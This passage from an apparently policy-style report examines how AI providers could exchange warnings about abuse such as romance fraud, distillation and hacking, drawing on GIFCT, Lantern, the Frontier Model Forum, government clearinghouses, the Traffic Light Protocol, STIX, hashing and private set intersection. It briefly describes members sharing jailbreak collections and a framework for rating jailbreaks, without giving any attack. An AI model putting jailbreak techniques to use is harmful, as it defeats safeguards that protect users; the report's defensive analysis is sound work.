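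A network can respond by making contributions a condition of access, though it may then drive away the small companies that need warnings most. Lantern instead expects companies to contribute voluntarily and publishes the names of those that do. Its report for 2025 also lists eight enrolled companies that were not yet contributing regularly, among them Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom.

A network can lose willing members for political reasons. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. Kaspersky ICS CERT, the Russian security company's team for industrial systems, objected in *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) that the decision called into question "the fundamental principle of trust". Kaspersky had an obvious interest, but its complaint has some force, since teams in Russia are best placed to act against machines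 there. But other members had to ask whether a Russian team could keep their warnings from a Russian intelligence service. FIRST had already suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, after the United States restricted exports to it.

AI providers would face this problem from the start. Ten of the 18 large providers are Chinese, and Anthropic accuses seven of those ten of distilling Claude. A forum without the Chinese providers would cover 28 of the 153 pairs of providers. Reports of hacking could still travel indirectly through China's national team, which belongs to both FIRST and APCERT, but reports of scams and influence campaigns could not.

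### A shared list of known files

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) shows that direct competitors can cooperate for years. Four technology companies founded it in 2017, when the Islamic State group was using social media heavily. Its main tool is a database of hashes, or file fingerprints. A member that finds a terrorist video adds the video's hash, and the others can look for matching files on their own services.

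GIFCT (2025) reports that at the end of 2024 it had 33 members and the database held about 2.3 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items, of which about 330,000 were images, 78,000 were videos and 200 were documents. It lists 24 services as connected or connecting to the database, counting Facebook, Instagram and their owner Meta separately. Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement get access. The database contains nothing about the user who posted a file. A match does not delete anything, and each company reviews its own copy and applies its own rules.

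The forum started with images and videos from groups on the UN's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIS, the material its members were least likely to argue about. It later added attackers' own footage, manifestos and some kinds of propaganda. About 76% of the hashes with a label for behaviour now fall under glorifying terrorist acts, which is easier to dispute than whether a group is on a sanctions list. The 2% that have feedback mostly drew agreement, but members may have commented on the easy ones, so this is weak evidence about the other 98%.

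GIFCT also alerts members when an attack produces footage that is likely to spread, and did so seven times in 2024. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) counts 14 activations for the following year. It also lists Anthropic among seven new members, so at least one AI provider already belongs to the forum.

Several of its practices would suit AI providers. They could begin with abuse that all of them prohibit in similar terms, such as romance fraud, and leave disputed categories for later. They could also require every member to handle appeals and regularly publish enforcement figures, as GIFCT does. This would require a real change from OpenAI, which publishes no totals for its bans and appeals. If the shared store left out user data, it would be much less useful to anyone with a subpoena.

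Sharing hashes would work less well for AI providers. A propaganda video stays the same when people repost it, but a model writes each love letter afresh, so 10,000 letters from one scam may have 10,000 different hashes. Even for terrorist material, Tech Against Terrorism describes hash sharing as relatively underdeveloped, partly because the meaning of a file depends on its context. AI providers could still share hashes of material that abusers reuse, such as a stolen portrait uploaded to many accounts. They could also hash a fixed instruction, but a match would also flag innocent people who had copied the same text, like the dating-advice business in the invented case.

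### Lantern and warnings about accounts

The Tech Coalition launched Lantern in 2023 to fight child sexual exploitation online. Lantern goes further than GIFCT because its members can share information about people. The "signals" they share can be web links, hashes, keywords, usernames or email addresses. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025), a company must pass a review, sign a legal agreement with the other participants, train its staff and complete a compliance check every year. One of the 26 companies failed the check for 2024 and had to leave. Staff must review a signal before sending it, and the recipient must investigate again before acting on it.

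| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies enrolled | 26 | 31 |
| Companies that shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| New signals | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Signals containing account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Accounts that recipients acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Companies reporting results | 10 | 26 |

The number of signals more than tripled because of increases in links, hashes and keywords, but the number about accounts fell by 87%. Recipients acted against 69% fewer accounts, even though more companies reported. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse the decline in account information, and warns that changes from year to year partly reflect how companies count. The row on account information is the most relevant to AI providers, since a shared card or email address would lead the French provider to the scam group.

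The Tech Coalition describes the accounts as additional results that cooperation made possible, which is probably too generous. The count leaves out what the sender had already done, but a recipient might have found some of the accounts without help. In one 2025 case, signals from Meta matched several accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed.

Narrow exchanges seem to work better than broad ones. Two participants tried exchanging usernames directly. Offenders on the first platform were telling people to contact them under particular names on the second, and the second company took action on 73.5% of the names it received. The sample may have been small, and the names were confirmed before the exchange, so a broad database is unlikely to match that rate. In a less direct trial with the payment companies Block, PayPal and Western Union, 1,935 signals led to 108 investigations, about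 one for every 18, according to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*. During the trial, the payment companies could receive signals but not send any, and they often lacked the context to investigate.

Lost context can also hurt innocent people. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, found that some participants handled signals more diligently than others. It warns that a signal loses more of its context as it moves between platforms, and that the harm of wrongly losing access grows when several companies act on the same mistake. Because each company decides for itself, a user who wrongly lost access would have to appeal to each one. An AI provider that sends a warning should therefore record who received it, so that it can send a correction if an appeal succeeds.

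Lantern excludes police and governments, but the separation is incomplete. Three participants told the Tech Coalition that they had received requests for information related to Lantern in 2024. In another case, a police request to Meta started the investigation. Meta then sent signals through Lantern, the payments company Block found and closed 18 linked accounts, and the police later made several arrests. A government request about a dissident could spread to several companies in the same way, and only the reviewers at each company could stop it. Lantern's narrow purpose makes this less likely, and AI providers would lose some of that protection if they covered fraud, hacking and influence campaigns in one system.

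Two features of Lantern would be awkward for AI providers. It runs on software that Meta built and hosts, and an AI company would hesitate to store warnings about its customers with a competitor. Its username signals also depend on offenders advertising their accounts on other platforms. A scammer using ChatGPT has no reason to name his Mistral account, so AI providers would depend more on payment cards, email addresses and reused prompts.

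Human review on both sides and the option of sending a signal to one chosen company would transfer well. So would a separate section for financial institutions, which in the invented case could warn German banks about the scammers' accounts. AI firms already play a small part in this work. OpenAI has a seat on the Tech Coalition's board, and Lantern plans a working group for companies that offer AI services. In 2025, however, social media companies supplied all 5,641 signals that Lantern classed as AI-related, most of them links to services that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

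Competing AI providers can still cooperate. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. Each company protects its own product by doing so. In the romance fraud case, the victims are strangers in Germany, and the company that does the work of warning others gains little from it.

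### The invented case: reaching the French provider

The American provider's investigator first writes to the address for abuse reports on the French provider's website and gets an automatic reply. She then turns to a former colleague, now at a French bank, who knows the head of the French provider's fraud team and introduces them. The two speak by video, and each checks the other's identity by calling back through the main number of the other's company.

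She says only that her company has closed a group of accounts for romance fraud in German and has reason to think that the group uses other models. They agree that any details will go to two named people at the French provider, who will use them only to investigate this fraud and will not pass them to anyone else without asking. The French team will make its own decision about every account. She will tell them if any of her 50 bans turns out to be wrong. This takes four days, during which the French accounts keep producing false profiles and forged customs papers.

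## The channels AI providers use now

The investigator in the invented case reached the French provider through a former colleague because no standing channel connected their companies. Parts of the industry do have such channels. Six American companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, the US government has started or promised several exchanges, and some large providers publish reports on abuse. These channels carry a good deal of information about hacking, weapons and attacks on the models themselves, but very little about ordinary fraud.

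### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers "unique to frontier AI", which means the most capable models of the day. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can share three kinds of information:

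- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from)
- threats, which the forum defines as threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including who may be behind them and how they work
- "capabilities of concern", meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks

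Because the members compete, the agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses that must all serve safety or security, including detecting threats, testing models and repairing the recipient's own systems. A company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may use it to strengthen its own model, but not simply to build a better product. It may also generate training data to close a known safety gap. These limits would be hard to enforce, because the sender cannot see what the recipient trains on, and a model that resists jailbreaks is also a better product.

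The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* announced that members had shared all three kinds of information, including whole collections of jailbreaks. The forum also planned to test sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

That trial had probably not begun by the autumn. In May the Frontier Model Forum wrote that it was still "working to expand" the arrangement beyond its six members. In June its director, Chris Meserole, named the same six in written evidence to a US House subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). In September the forum's *Publications* list had no entry for a new member or for the trial. The forum could have started the trial without announcing it, but it had announced its earlier steps.

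Every member of the forum is American. The absent companies include SpaceXAI in the United States, Mistral in France and all ten large Chinese providers. Six of the 18 large providers belong, which covers 15 of the 153 possible pairs, or about a tenth. Some pairs matter more than others, and the six include the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But an abuser who uses one of these alongside a French or Chinese model is outside the forum's reach.

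No published rule of the Frontier Model Forum excludes foreign companies. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must have the means to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute. Mistral might well qualify. A Chinese company accused of distilling Claude would be much harder to admit, because it would receive both the jailbreaks and the evidence of how its rivals had caught it.

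### Whether the agreement covers a romance scam

In the invented case, the American provider could not warn the French provider through the forum because the French provider is not a member. Even if it were, the forum probably would not cover the subject of the warning.

The scam group opened and paid for ordinary accounts, without breaking into a model or tampering with one. The forum describes its scope as deliberately narrow. A lawyer could argue that any account opened for fraud is unauthorised access because the provider's terms forbid it, but that reading would cover almost any breach of the rules. The agreement targets risks to national security and public safety, and its main examples are weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Romance fraud is also much older than AI, so it is hardly unique to frontier models.

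The forum's published definitions leave room for doubt, and members may interpret them more generously among themselves.

| Case | Inside the agreement? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A virology platform that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse | Very likely | Biological risk is one of the agreement's main targets |
| Fraudulent accounts that distil Claude | Probably | The users obtained access under false pretences |
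| The Russian-speaking espionage group GTG-20006 | Probably | Advanced cyberattacks are in scope, although the group attacked ministries and companies, not models |
| The false think tank in Latin America | Probably not | The operators used ChatGPT for propaganda and office work |
| The surveillance platform in Mali | Probably not | The harm came from a state agency's use of an ordinary coding tool |
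| The romance scam | No | Ordinary fraud through ordinary accounts |

The forum argues reasonably for a narrow scope. It warns that a vague mandate produces messages without context, which burden recipients, and that participation then declines. It would rather bring together the technical teams that work on a few severe risks. The child-safety programme Lantern offers some support for a narrow scope, since its best results came from a narrow exchange of usernames between two companies.

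However, this is an argument for giving fraud its own exchange rather than having none. The providers whose models the Chinese dating-app studio used needed one another's information about as much as they would have in a hacking case. Under the forum's published definitions, Anthropic would have had to send them its warning outside the agreement.

### Warnings about distillation

Several members began to act publicly against distillation in February 2026. OpenAI wrote to a House committee on 12 February, and Google published a report on distillation the same day. On 23 February Anthropic published its own account, and the forum issued a brief on the subject.

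In April, Bloomberg Law reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information on distillation through the forum. About two months later, Meserole described more limited cooperation to Congress. According to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, he said that antitrust law had forced the forum to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it at all.

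The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) quotes the first part of the same answer but leaves out the remarks on antitrust. Tech Policy Press warns that its transcript may contain small errors, but an error is unlikely here because Meserole repeated the point when the chairman asked him about it. His written evidence also asks for clearer legal guidance on distillation specifically.

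Both descriptions can be true. One company can tell another what a distillation campaign looks like, such as thousands of new accounts sending similar questions around the clock, without the two agreeing on how to respond. Agreeing to refuse the same customer would be a bigger step and would carry more risk under competition law.

The testimony is better evidence than the news report of what the forum itself had done, because Meserole is a named witness who spoke under oath and was in a position to know. However, he had a reason to emphasise the legal obstacle, since he was asking for guidance that would help his members. He also spoke only for the forum, so individual companies might have shared more with each other directly. Most likely, the companies in June 2026 were exchanging limited information on how to recognise distillation and had not planned any joint response.

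This kind of sharing also makes it harder to bring Chinese companies into any common system. According to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026), Chinese state media took the Bloomberg report as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress". A Chinese provider that received a fraud warning from a forum member could reasonably wonder whether the sender was also trying to learn about its customers.

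### Exchanges that governments run or plan

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) lets companies in one sector, such as banking or water supply, exchange security information. In 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, and would help AI companies exchange threat information and brief the government.

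In February 2026 the AI-ISAC was still a proposal. Nick Andersen of CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, called it "a pre-decisional memo" in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, and had no launch date. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, or designing the centre so badly that the industry would later set up a parallel group. The Frontier Model Forum is arguably that parallel group already. In June Meserole urged lawmakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. That would suit his own organisation, but it is also sensible because trust between companies takes time to build. The plan describes the centre as serving American critical infrastructure, and the administration had not settled who could join, so it is unknown whether a French provider could.

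#### Gold Eagle

The White House moved faster with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse it launched on 14 July 2026 under a June executive order. Gold Eagle deals with software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, and especially with the many that AI models now find. Companies and researchers report a flaw, the government helps judge how urgent it is, and the participants coordinate the repair. Officials developed the reporting platform with the Software Engineering Institute, home of the first computer emergency response team, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

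CyberScoop names the Treasury as Gold Eagle's manager, while SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported a day after the launch that the administration had not specified who would oversee daily operations. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that industry takes part voluntarily and that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected some help in deciding which flaws to fix first.

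According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse brings together leading AI developers and companies that run essential services, but officials did not name the developers. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) found it unclear how private companies would join and which rules would govern the information. It is also unclear from the launch coverage whether foreign companies may participate.

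Gold Eagle would not help with the scam group. A provider could report through it a flaw in hotel Wi-Fi equipment that it learned about from a hacker's conversations, but could not usefully report that a certain payment card belongs to a fraudster.

#### The CISA playbook and newer plans

In January 2025 CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a guide to what companies can voluntarily tell the agency about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. CISA wrote it with industry and foreign government partners, and foreign companies can follow it. But the playbook mostly covers attacks on AI systems, and a scammer can use a model without attacking it. Companies that follow the playbook also share information with CISA rather than with other providers.

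Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Among other things, it would set standards for reporting safety incidents. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

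The second plan comes from the US government's Super Intelligence Force. At its first meeting in October 2026, it asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up ways of reporting AI incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Incident reporting does not meet the French provider's need. The Frontier Model Forum defines an incident report as a formal notice that a company sends to an authority after a specific event, whereas information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. A report to the Pentagon or to a new standards body might never reach another provider, and it would come after the harm. The forum also warns against mixing the two, because companies will share less if they fear that informal warnings will trigger a legal duty to report.

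#### Europe and Asia

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including foreign companies that offer them in the EU, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents are events such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure, so 50 fraudulent accounts would be unlikely to qualify. The Act doesn't oblige the AI Office to pass a warning from one provider to another.

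Britain's AI Security Institute works directly with foreign developers. Meserole cites its evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That work concerns what models can do and provides little information about who is misusing them. In Asia, as in Europe, national computer emergency response teams can take reports of hacking, but it is less clear whether any Asian government runs an exchange designed for AI providers.

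Taken together, the channels are open to foreign companies as follows.

| Channel | State of development | What it carries | Foreign companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | In use since 2025 | Model weaknesses, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | No published bar, but no foreign members |
| Distillation sharing | Reported in April 2026 | Ways to recognise distillation | The three companies named are American |
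| AI-ISAC | Draft plan in February 2026 | AI-related security threats | Undecided |
| Gold Eagle | Launched in July 2026 | Software flaws | No clear rule |
| CISA playbook | Published in January 2025 | Voluntary reports to CISA | May follow it |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for early 2027 at the latest | Incident reports, among other things | All three founders are American |
| EU incident reports | In force | Serious incidents | Must report if they offer covered models in the EU |
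| Public threat reports | Published regularly | Selected cases and methods | Anyone may read them |

### What public threat reports can carry

Of these channels, only public threat reports already reach every provider. Mistral and Alibaba can both read Anthropic's reports. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, said at the June hearing that Google normally publishes what it learns when it is useful to defenders. Google updates its AI threat tracker every quarter.

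A public report can prompt another company to investigate, as Meta's did in the Stop News case, without either company joining a forum or signing an agreement. Private notices can also draw attention to public reports. Before the 2025 agreement, the Frontier Model Forum arranged for the relevant researchers at other member companies to be told about OpenAI's threat reports.

But a public report has to leave out much of the best evidence. The strongest links between the scam group's accounts are payment cards and login records, and a provider cannot publish its customers' card numbers. For hacking, the evidence a provider can publish is often enough, because the name of a malicious program or the address of an attacker's server helps defenders without exposing many innocent people. The fake "cloud sync" program in the hotel Wi-Fi campaign was evidence of this kind, but a romance scam leaves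 less of it.

If the American provider published the group's widowed-engineer instruction, the French provider could search its own records for the text and would probably find the group's accounts quickly. But the scammers could also read the report and change the wording the same day. Curious readers would also paste the instruction into chatbots, adding matches from innocent users to later searches.

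Quarterly reports are also slow. A case discovered at a random moment would wait about six weeks on average to be published, even if the provider needed no time to write it up. The investigator's former colleague took four days to arrange a conversation. Publishing sooner would help the French provider but might interfere with an ongoing investigation.

Public reports therefore help other companies learn what to look for more than they help them identify which accounts to close. They also inform lawmakers. Meserole relied on reports by Google and Anthropic when he told Congress that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea were using AI agents. The evidence may be right, but much of it came from two of the companies that support his organisation, and Congress had few independent sources to check it against.

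### Published results

The Frontier Model Forum says its first year of information sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It has not published how many warnings were sent, how many members sent them, or how many accounts were closed as a result. The claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot tell whether members share information often or circulate only a few documents a year.

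The Frontier Model Forum has used shared information to write guidance on handling requests that could serve either research or an attack, and to build sets of test questions. It plans to share some resources only privately because they would help attackers. The forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which is public, describes a common scale for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. Assessors score how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover.

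A common scale is useful because companies may otherwise disagree about which jailbreak to fix first, but nobody has yet shown that this one works. The forum still plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Executives from five of the six members praised the framework in the announcement. Meta was the exception, though its absence may not be significant.

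Other results come from single cases, most of which went through no formal channel, such as WhatsApp's lead on the Poipet scam and the help that Anthropic and OpenAI gave Microsoft with the hotel Wi-Fi campaign. These cases show that a warning from one company can help another, but companies choose which cases to publish and probably rarely publish warnings that led nowhere. The public also does not know what the other providers did after Anthropic warned them about the dating-app studio.

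The government schemes have published even less. In July 2026 the White House announced that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports and setting priorities for repairs, but it did not say how many flaws had been fixed as a result. No published data show whether the distillation sharing has led to any account closures. At the June hearing, Joyce said that Google's action in January against IPIDEA, a network that hid its customers' traffic behind other people's internet connections, had disrupted more than 500 threat actors. That figure measures a takedown by Google, not the results of sharing between AI providers.

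As of late 2026, no AI provider appears to have published how many accounts it closed because of another AI provider's warning. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so such figures might reveal which company sent what, but an annual total of warnings, closed accounts and reversed bans would reveal little. Lantern publishes most of this about a far more sensitive crime, even though its figures show how few of its companies shared signals in 2024.

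## Choosing what to send and acting on what arrives

The American investigator now has two contacts at the French provider and must decide what to tell them. A detailed message would make the group's French accounts easier to find, but it would also reveal more about people, some of whom may be victims, captives or customers with no part in the fraud. People who exchange warnings about computer attacks have the same worry. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations, and 17 named the exposure of sensitive information as a difficulty.

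### What a provider can share

Security analysts often rank indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change, in a scheme called the pyramid of pain. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) puts file hashes at the bottom, because an attacker can change a program's hash just by recompiling it. IP addresses, domain names, traces on a network and tools come next, and the attacker's methods are at the top. Indicators near the top last longer but also match more innocent activity.

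An AI provider can rank its information by how much it exposes. The lifetimes below are rough estimates because researchers have studied network addresses far more than cards or prompts.

| What the sender shares | Use to the recipient | How quickly it goes stale | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Reviewers learn what to look for, but many innocent accounts fit | Months or years | Almost nothing about any person |
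| Prompt patterns | Can lead straight to accounts that use the same script | As soon as the group rewrites the script | Little, if the sender removes names |
| Network addresses | Good for an attacker's own server, poor for a VPN | Often within days | Rough location, and other people who share the address |
| Payment and phone identifiers | Precise links between accounts | Weeks or months, until the abuser changes card or number | One person's finances or phone, possibly a theft victim's |
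| Names | Weak, because scammers invent them and strangers share them | A false name may last for one victim | A person's identity, tied to an accusation |
| Conversations | The best evidence of what the user intended | Slowly as evidence, quickly as something to search for | Everything the user wrote, including victims' details |

To counter distillation, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggests that American companies could share account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. These examples do not include names or conversations.

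Network addresses are of limited use. An address is precise if it belongs to a server that only the attacker uses, less precise if a cloud company regularly reassigns it, and least precise if the attacker has hijacked somebody's legitimate server. Abusers also change addresses quickly. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of spam in which criminals used 66% of the abusive addresses for a single day.

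A payment card or an API key gives a stronger link, but it can lead to the wrong person. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic found that an attacker had used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider that shared that key's account details would have pointed its partners to the company the key was stolen from. Phone numbers can also lead to the wrong person, because operators give abandoned numbers to new customers.

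With any indicator, the recipient needs to know who used it, for what, when the sender last saw it, and how long it is likely to stay useful. Paine and colleagues found that people cut more of this context when they share with larger groups, or with groups whose members trust one another less. That favours sharing between two companies over sharing with 18 at once.

Removing sensitive details takes judgement. Vasan and colleagues planted a victim organisation's details in reports of real attacks and asked three AI models to remove them. The models found nearly every planted identifier when the instructions put privacy first, but they had difficulty telling the attacker's infrastructure from the victim's and were poor at judging what the recipient would still need. In a romance scam, the equivalent mistake would be deleting the scammer's bank account number and leaving in the victim's.

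### How far a message may travel

The sender also has to say who else may see the message, which is the purpose of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) that response teams use. A British government body created it in 1999, and FIRST, the forum of response teams, took over its standardisation in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The current version dates from August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant:

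- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT is for people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also allows the recipient to inform its clients, if they need to know.
- TLP:GREEN is for the recipient's wider community, but not for public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR is for anyone.

A recipient who wants to share more widely must get the sender's explicit permission. The two amber labels are easy to confuse, and Paine and colleagues reverse them in a standard reference from the Internet Engineering Task Force. A company that relied on that document might pass its clients a card number meant only for internal use.

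For the scam group's cards, TLP:RED would probably be too strict, because the two French contacts could not share them with the colleague who searches payment records. TLP:GREEN would be far too loose, because it allows sharing with everyone in cybersecurity unless the sender defines the community.

TLP labels restrict who can see information but not how recipients use it. A recipient could obey TLP:RED and still ban every matching customer, or use the data to improve a product. To limit use, a sender can add its own restrictions, such as "for investigating this fraud only", which recipients must follow.

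### Formats that software can read

Two companies that exchange a warning a month can use email. Larger exchanges need a format that software can process. The most common is STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression), which the non-profit MITRE introduced in 2012 with the US Department of Homeland Security. A companion protocol, TAXII, carries STIX data between servers. MISP, the Malware Information Sharing Platform, is a program for exchanging indicators and also has its own format.

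In the current version of STIX, an indicator is a short structured text with the pattern to look for and the date it becomes valid. The sender can add an expiry date, a confidence score and a TLP label, and can later mark the indicator as revoked. STIX has no standard object for a payment card, though users can define extensions. MISP has ready-made fields for card and phone numbers, so it may suit fraud cases better.

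Threat data shared in a good format can still be wrong or hard to use. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, collected about 6 million STIX objects that ten public sources had shared between 2014 and 2023. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of them. About 19% of the data on threat actors was incorrect, and only 0.09% of the indicators contained a rule that software could use to detect an attack. Over half of the indicators described the threat in ordinary prose, so a person still had to read them.

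### Why hashing protects phone numbers badly

A provider may send a hash of a phone number, hoping to avoid sending the number itself. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, always gives the same result for the same input, and is practically impossible to reverse. The French provider could hash its own customers' numbers and look for matches.

When there are few possible inputs, however, someone can hash them all and look for a match instead of running the function backwards. A phone number with ten unknown digits has 10 billion possible values. One good graphics card can compute more than a billion common hashes per second, so it can try every number in under ten seconds. Payment card numbers have the same weakness. A typical one has 16 digits, of which at least the first six identify the issuer and the last is a check digit calculated from the others, leaving at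 most a billion possibilities for any one issuer.

A deliberately slow hash function helps only a little, because someone guessing every number does just 1,000 times as much work as the honest recipient. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, the French provider would need about 12 days on one processor core to hash the numbers of its 10 million customers. Someone trying all 10 billion numbers would need 32 years on one core, but only 12 days on a thousand.

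Hashing the numbers with a secret key protects the list if somebody steals it in transit, because outsiders cannot guess the numbers without the key. The company that receives the list needs the key to make comparisons, so it can guess them too, and privacy law may still treat the hashed numbers as personal data.

Hashing works better for long prompts, because nobody can try every possible paragraph. But changing one comma produces a completely different hash. A sender can instead hash short overlapping runs of words, so a lightly edited prompt still partly matches, although shorter runs are easier to guess.

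### Comparing lists without showing them

Private set intersection is a family of techniques that let two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. One classic version uses the fact that the order of exponents does not matter: (*h*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>*b*</sup> equals (*h*<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>*a*</sup>. Both companies turn each card number into a number *h* in the same way, and calculate in a system where nobody can feasibly work back from *h*<sup>*a*</sup> to *a*. The American provider picks a secret *a* and the French provider a secret *b*. They then proceed as follows:

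1. The French provider sends *h*<sup>*b*</sup> for each customer's card.
2. The American provider raises each of these to the power *a* and returns them in the same order. It also sends *h*<sup>*a*</sup> for each of the scam group's cards.
3. The French provider raises the group's values to the power *b* and checks which of them equal a value it got back.

The French provider learns which of its own customers' cards are on the American list. It can't guess the other cards on the list by itself, because it would need *a*. The American provider sees only scrambled values and their number. A French list of 10 million cards, at 32 bytes each, takes up about 320 megabytes in each direction, which is manageable.

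A dishonest French provider could abuse this method by adding millions of invented card numbers to its own list to test them, so the American provider would have to limit the size of that list and the number of runs. The method also cannot show whether a card on a list belongs there.

*Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components* (2024) describes a 2022 proposal for sharing threat intelligence this way. The proposal combines private set intersection with Bloom filters, which are compact summaries of a list that sometimes report a false match but never miss a true one. In 2023, Paine and colleagues still listed privacy-preserving sharing as a research topic. For a handful of cards in a single case, a keyed hash under a strict agreement is simpler. Private matching would be worth the effort if providers compared lists every day.

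### Why most matches can be wrong

Suppose the French provider has 10 million accounts and the scam group's 50 are the only abusive ones. It receives an indicator, such as a pattern based on the group's opening instruction, that matches 90% of the group's accounts and 0.01% of the others. Searching with it finds 45 of the group's accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 4% of the matches belong to the group.

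The provider has about 200,000 innocent accounts for each abusive one, so an indicator that wrongly matches one innocent account in 10,000 would match about 20 innocent accounts for each abusive account the provider has. In general, if a provider has *A* abusive accounts and *N* innocent ones, and an indicator matches a share *r* of the abusive accounts and a share *f* of the innocent ones, the share of matches that are correct is *Ar* / (*Ar* + *Nf*).

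The reviewer now requires a second indicator, such as activity during the group's working shift. About 90% of the group's accounts match it, but only 1% of innocent accounts do. If the two indicators are independent, about 80% of the group's accounts and 0.0001% of innocent accounts match both.

| | One indicator | Two independent indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Group's accounts found | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
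| Innocent accounts matched | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of matches that are right | 4% | 80% |
| Review time at 10 minutes per account | 174 hours | 8 hours |

As in the American provider's own search, the improvement depends on the indicators being independent. If innocent accounts that match the first indicator are ten times as likely as others to match the second, about 100 innocent accounts match both, and the share of correct matches falls to 29%.

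If the group had no accounts at the French provider, the first search would still return about 1,000 accounts, all of them innocent. So a long list of matches is no evidence that the group has accounts there.

### A match opens an investigation

A match therefore justifies investigating an account, but does not by itself justify banning it. Even with two indicators, a provider that banned every match would close ten innocent accounts along with 40 abusive ones. It would also miss the group's other ten accounts, which a reviewer could probably find by tracing the cards and logins of the 40.

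Research on network security also distinguishes between acting on shared intelligence automatically and using it as a lead. Li, Dunn and colleagues point out in *Reading the Tea Leaves* that false entries on a list can disrupt a company that automatically blocks everything on it, while an investigator who only wants extra clues can tolerate some. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) describes a system that gives each piece of shared intelligence a confidence status, which determines whether software may act on it automatically.

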